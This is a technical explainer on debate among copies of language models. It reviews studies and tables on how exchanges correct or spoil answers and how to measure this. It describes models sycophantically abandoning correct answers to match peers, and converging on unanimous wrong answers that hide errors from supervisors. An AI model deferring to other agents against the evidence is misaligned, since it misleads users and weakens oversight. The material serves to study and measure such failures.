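| Six lines asserting the same wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines, each from a numbered person | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the prompt gave the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The verdicts-only run therefore measures how a model responds to a stated answer, and a designer who wants to know whether the peers matter needs a version without speakers. The difference between the first two rows is also a reason to make the reflection control's prompt about as long as the others.

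These models may have been unusually easy to disturb. Even when all six lines contained the right answer, with no speaker attributed, models that had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer 25.7% of the time.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose three copies of a model split two to one on 100 questions. The majority is right on 60, and the dissenter is right on the other 40. The copies then exchange messages and vote again.

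| | Right after the exchange | Wrong after the exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The exchange corrected 20 wrong answers and made 20 right answers wrong, so the vote is still right on 60 questions. Suppose also that the copies now all agree on 90 questions, 54 of them answered correctly and 36 incorrectly, and are still split on the rest. The other measures would then change as follows.

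| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 60% | 60% |
| Average accuracy of the copies | 53.3% | 59.3% |
| Unanimous answers | 0 | 90 |
| Unanimous wrong answers | 0 | 36 |
| Effective independent voters | 9.3 | 1.1 |

The exchange has made the group harder to supervise, because 36 wrong answers no longer come with a visible disagreement. It has also used more tokens. Someone who looked only at agreement, or only at how the average copy did, would think that the exchange had helped.

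A designer should report the number of switches in each direction as well as the rates. Here the exchange corrected half of the wrong majorities and overturned only a third of the right ones, yet accuracy stayed the same.

The figure of 9.3 effective voters from three copies is an artefact of selecting questions on which the copies disagreed. On those questions, whenever one copy is wrong, another is right, so their errors look negatively correlated. The designer should calculate the effective number of voters over all the questions, including those on which the copies agreed, and compare the exchange with the reflection control.

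A hundred contested questions are also too few to show that an exchange makes no difference. With 40 switches in all, the difference between corrections and losses has a margin of error of about 12 questions. The designer would need roughly 1,250 contested questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain at the same rate of switching.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, drew up the same kind of table for real debates. They call it a collapse when a debate loses a correct majority and a correction when it fixes a wrong one. When three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 exam questions, accuracy barely moved, from 76.0% to 75.5%, because six collapses nearly cancelled out five corrections. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports that many wins and losses cancelled out, leaving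 debate only slightly ahead of a vote. The balance was worse on one dataset in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, where the panel's label was right in only 29.6% of the cases where it differed from the single model's, compared with 54.3% on another dataset.

### When stronger models are the majority

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three and compared votes before and after two rounds of debate. GPT-4o mini was the strongest when answering alone, and Mistral the weakest. The table shows the groups one might expect to be safe, those in which the stronger model had two of the three votes.

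| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Accuracy fell in eight of the nine cases. Each fall in the GPT-4o mini groups is small enough to be due to chance, but the Llama groups lost seven to eight points. Across all ten groups and three tests, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases. But it helped some mixed groups, and a group with one copy of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

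When models changed between right and wrong answers, they more often went from right to wrong. A model was most likely to make that change when no peer shared its answer. This pattern fits sycophantic convergence. But Wynn and colleagues only compared votes before and after debate, so some of the harmful changes may have come from answering again rather than from the debate.

Yao and colleagues tried to measure deference directly. They had GPT-5 mini read the debates and score each reply from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On commonsense questions, the scores correlated at 0.90 with how often models abandoned right answers. Part of that correlation is built in, because the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to look for answers changed to match others. A high score is still a good reason to read a transcript, but it can't replace a run without peers.

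### Three routes to failure

Deference is only one way a debate can go wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer questions over three rounds. In one condition the copies read their peers' responses, in another each reconsidered alone, and in a third each read solutions to unrelated problems. The third condition tests whether extra text in the prompt changes answers by itself. GSM-Hard consists of word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of difficult exam questions.

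| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

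Debate scored lower than reconsidering alone in every row, though with Llama the difference could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways these losses arise, the first of which is conformity. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen copies adopted the most common answer of the previous round 85.5% of the time. That figure includes cases where the common answer was right, so it measures how strongly the copies converged but not how much harm this did.

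In the second route, reading peers' work disrupts a model's own reasoning. Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers on GSM-Hard, but its copies agreed with one another less after debating than after reconsidering alone, so they can't simply have been following the majority.

The third is that the final vote discards right answers. At least one Llama copy was right on 69.3% of the MMLU-Hard questions, but the vote was right on only 45.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna go too far in treating this gap as knowledge that the group had and lost, because ten random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time.

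The right remedy depends on which route a system is taking. Rising agreement on wrong answers points to conformity, while harmful switches with falling agreement point to disruption. If right answers are common among the models but are rarely chosen, the designer should check the decision rule first.

### Remedies that failed

Several simple remedies for these failures had little effect when researchers tested them:

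- Wynn and colleagues told models that they would earn a payoff for each right answer. Harmful switches did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose.
- Yao and colleagues gave models personas ranging from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker". The best of 45 combinations for two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.87% on commonsense questions, compared with 83.62% without personas. Choosing the best of 45 on the same questions probably exaggerates even that gain.
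- Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen copy read two peers instead of nine, but debate still never beat reconsidering alone. More random sampling made the first answers more varied, but the copies agreed just as much by the end.
- Ferreira and colleagues gave the copies distinct reasoning styles, which generally lowered accuracy. Mixing different models didn't rescue debate either, since the mixed teams scored about one point below a vote among nine answers from the same models.

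A more drastic remedy is to ignore the debate and return the first vote. Li, Liu and Yuen calculated what this would have done in 6,525 debates between copies of open models. It would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. These debates were therefore more accurate than a vote on the first answers. But each debate used twelve responses and the vote only three, so the result doesn't show that debate would beat a vote that used the same amount of compute.

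They also tested a rule that restores the first majority whenever the first round of discussion overturns it. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, the rule prevented 74 collapses but blocked 56 corrections. All the benefit came from four model runs with many collapses. In the remaining debates, the rule prevented no collapses and blocked seven corrections. A designer needs the table of switches for a particular system before adopting such a rule.

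### Ties and other scoring problems

In a further experiment, Li, Liu and Yuen got the opposite result from Bertalanič and Fortuna. Across 12 multiple-choice set-ups, groups whose members reconsidered alone scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below groups that debated. Much of this difference arose because three copies reconsidering alone more often ended with three different answers, and the scoring counted such ties as wrong. When ties instead earned the average credit for a random choice among the tied answers, the groups that reconsidered alone scored between 1.6 points below and 0.4 points above the groups that debated.

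Ten copies tie less often than three, and Bertalanič and Fortuna broke ties by confidence, which may explain part of the disagreement. But ties probably don't explain all of it. Li, Liu and Yuen also tested models that reason at length before answering. In all eleven set-ups, these models gave fewer right answers when they reconsidered alone than when they debated, and the difference was reliable in seven.

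Other technical details can matter as much as the exchange. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could read, without triggering an error message. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it. Their software also had to take the last answer stated in each response, because debating models often quote a peer's answer before giving their own.

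Length limits can cause similar problems. In a trial by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a cap of 350 tokens left 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers on MMLU-Hard unusable. They raised the cap for that test but kept it for GSM-Hard, so some of Ministral's apparent disruption there may have come from responses being cut off.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these results come from tests with known answers, and most are multiple-choice. The main tests that aren't multiple-choice are the arithmetic and word problems, where a model has to produce a number. Li, Liu and Yuen's counts of collapses come entirely from multiple-choice questions that models answered without tools or documents, so the counts may not carry over to writing a report or planning a project.

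Free text can sometimes be scored against a partial answer key. Ferreira and colleagues had models write short biographies of computer scientists, split each one into claims, and asked other models to check the claims against a reference article. Of the claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the article, 54.6% were correct with a single model and 55.6% after debate.

On questions of opinion, a designer can't count corrections, but can still measure how far the messages move the models. Qian privately instructed one model to oppose its peer's main conclusion. Compared with the original debates, the share of the peer's replies that expressed disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of cases in which it changed its chosen option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Qian also replaced an argument with neutral filler of about the same length to check whether the argument had any effect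 beyond adding text. Tests like these can show that an exchange changes almost nothing, which is a good reason to drop it, but they can't show whether a change was for the better.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose scoring the discussion itself. Their measures cover how much models revise their positions with good reasons, whether they move towards the rest of the group, whether disagreement narrows gradually, and whether one model dominates. For the last of these, let *p*ₐ be model *a*'s share of all the influence in a debate among *A* models. The measure is

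asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ *p*ₐ ln *p*ₐ) / ln *A*

It is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one model has all of it. For three models with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.42.

People compared pairs of debates about city planning and politics and chose the better discussion. Choosing by the average of the process measures gave the same answer 70% to 75% of the time, while choosing by whether the models reached consensus did so 51% to 57% of the time, close to chance. But people had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which are much the same qualities the measures score. A model that moves towards the group may also be deferring to it, and the measures depend on another model's judgment of whether its reasons are good.

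On exam questions with known answers, groups that began with a wrong majority ended up right in 74% of debates with high process scores and 40% of those with low ones. This is encouraging, but some of the process measures give higher scores when someone changes an answer, which has to happen for a group to recover from a wrong majority. Process scores are more useful for finding transcripts to read than for deciding whether an exchange improved the answers.

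Sometimes the correct answer becomes known after the models have deliberated. In the chest-pain case, a scan may settle the diagnosis within hours. If the software has kept the first verdicts, the messages and the final answer, the designer can count corrections and losses on real patients instead of exam questions.
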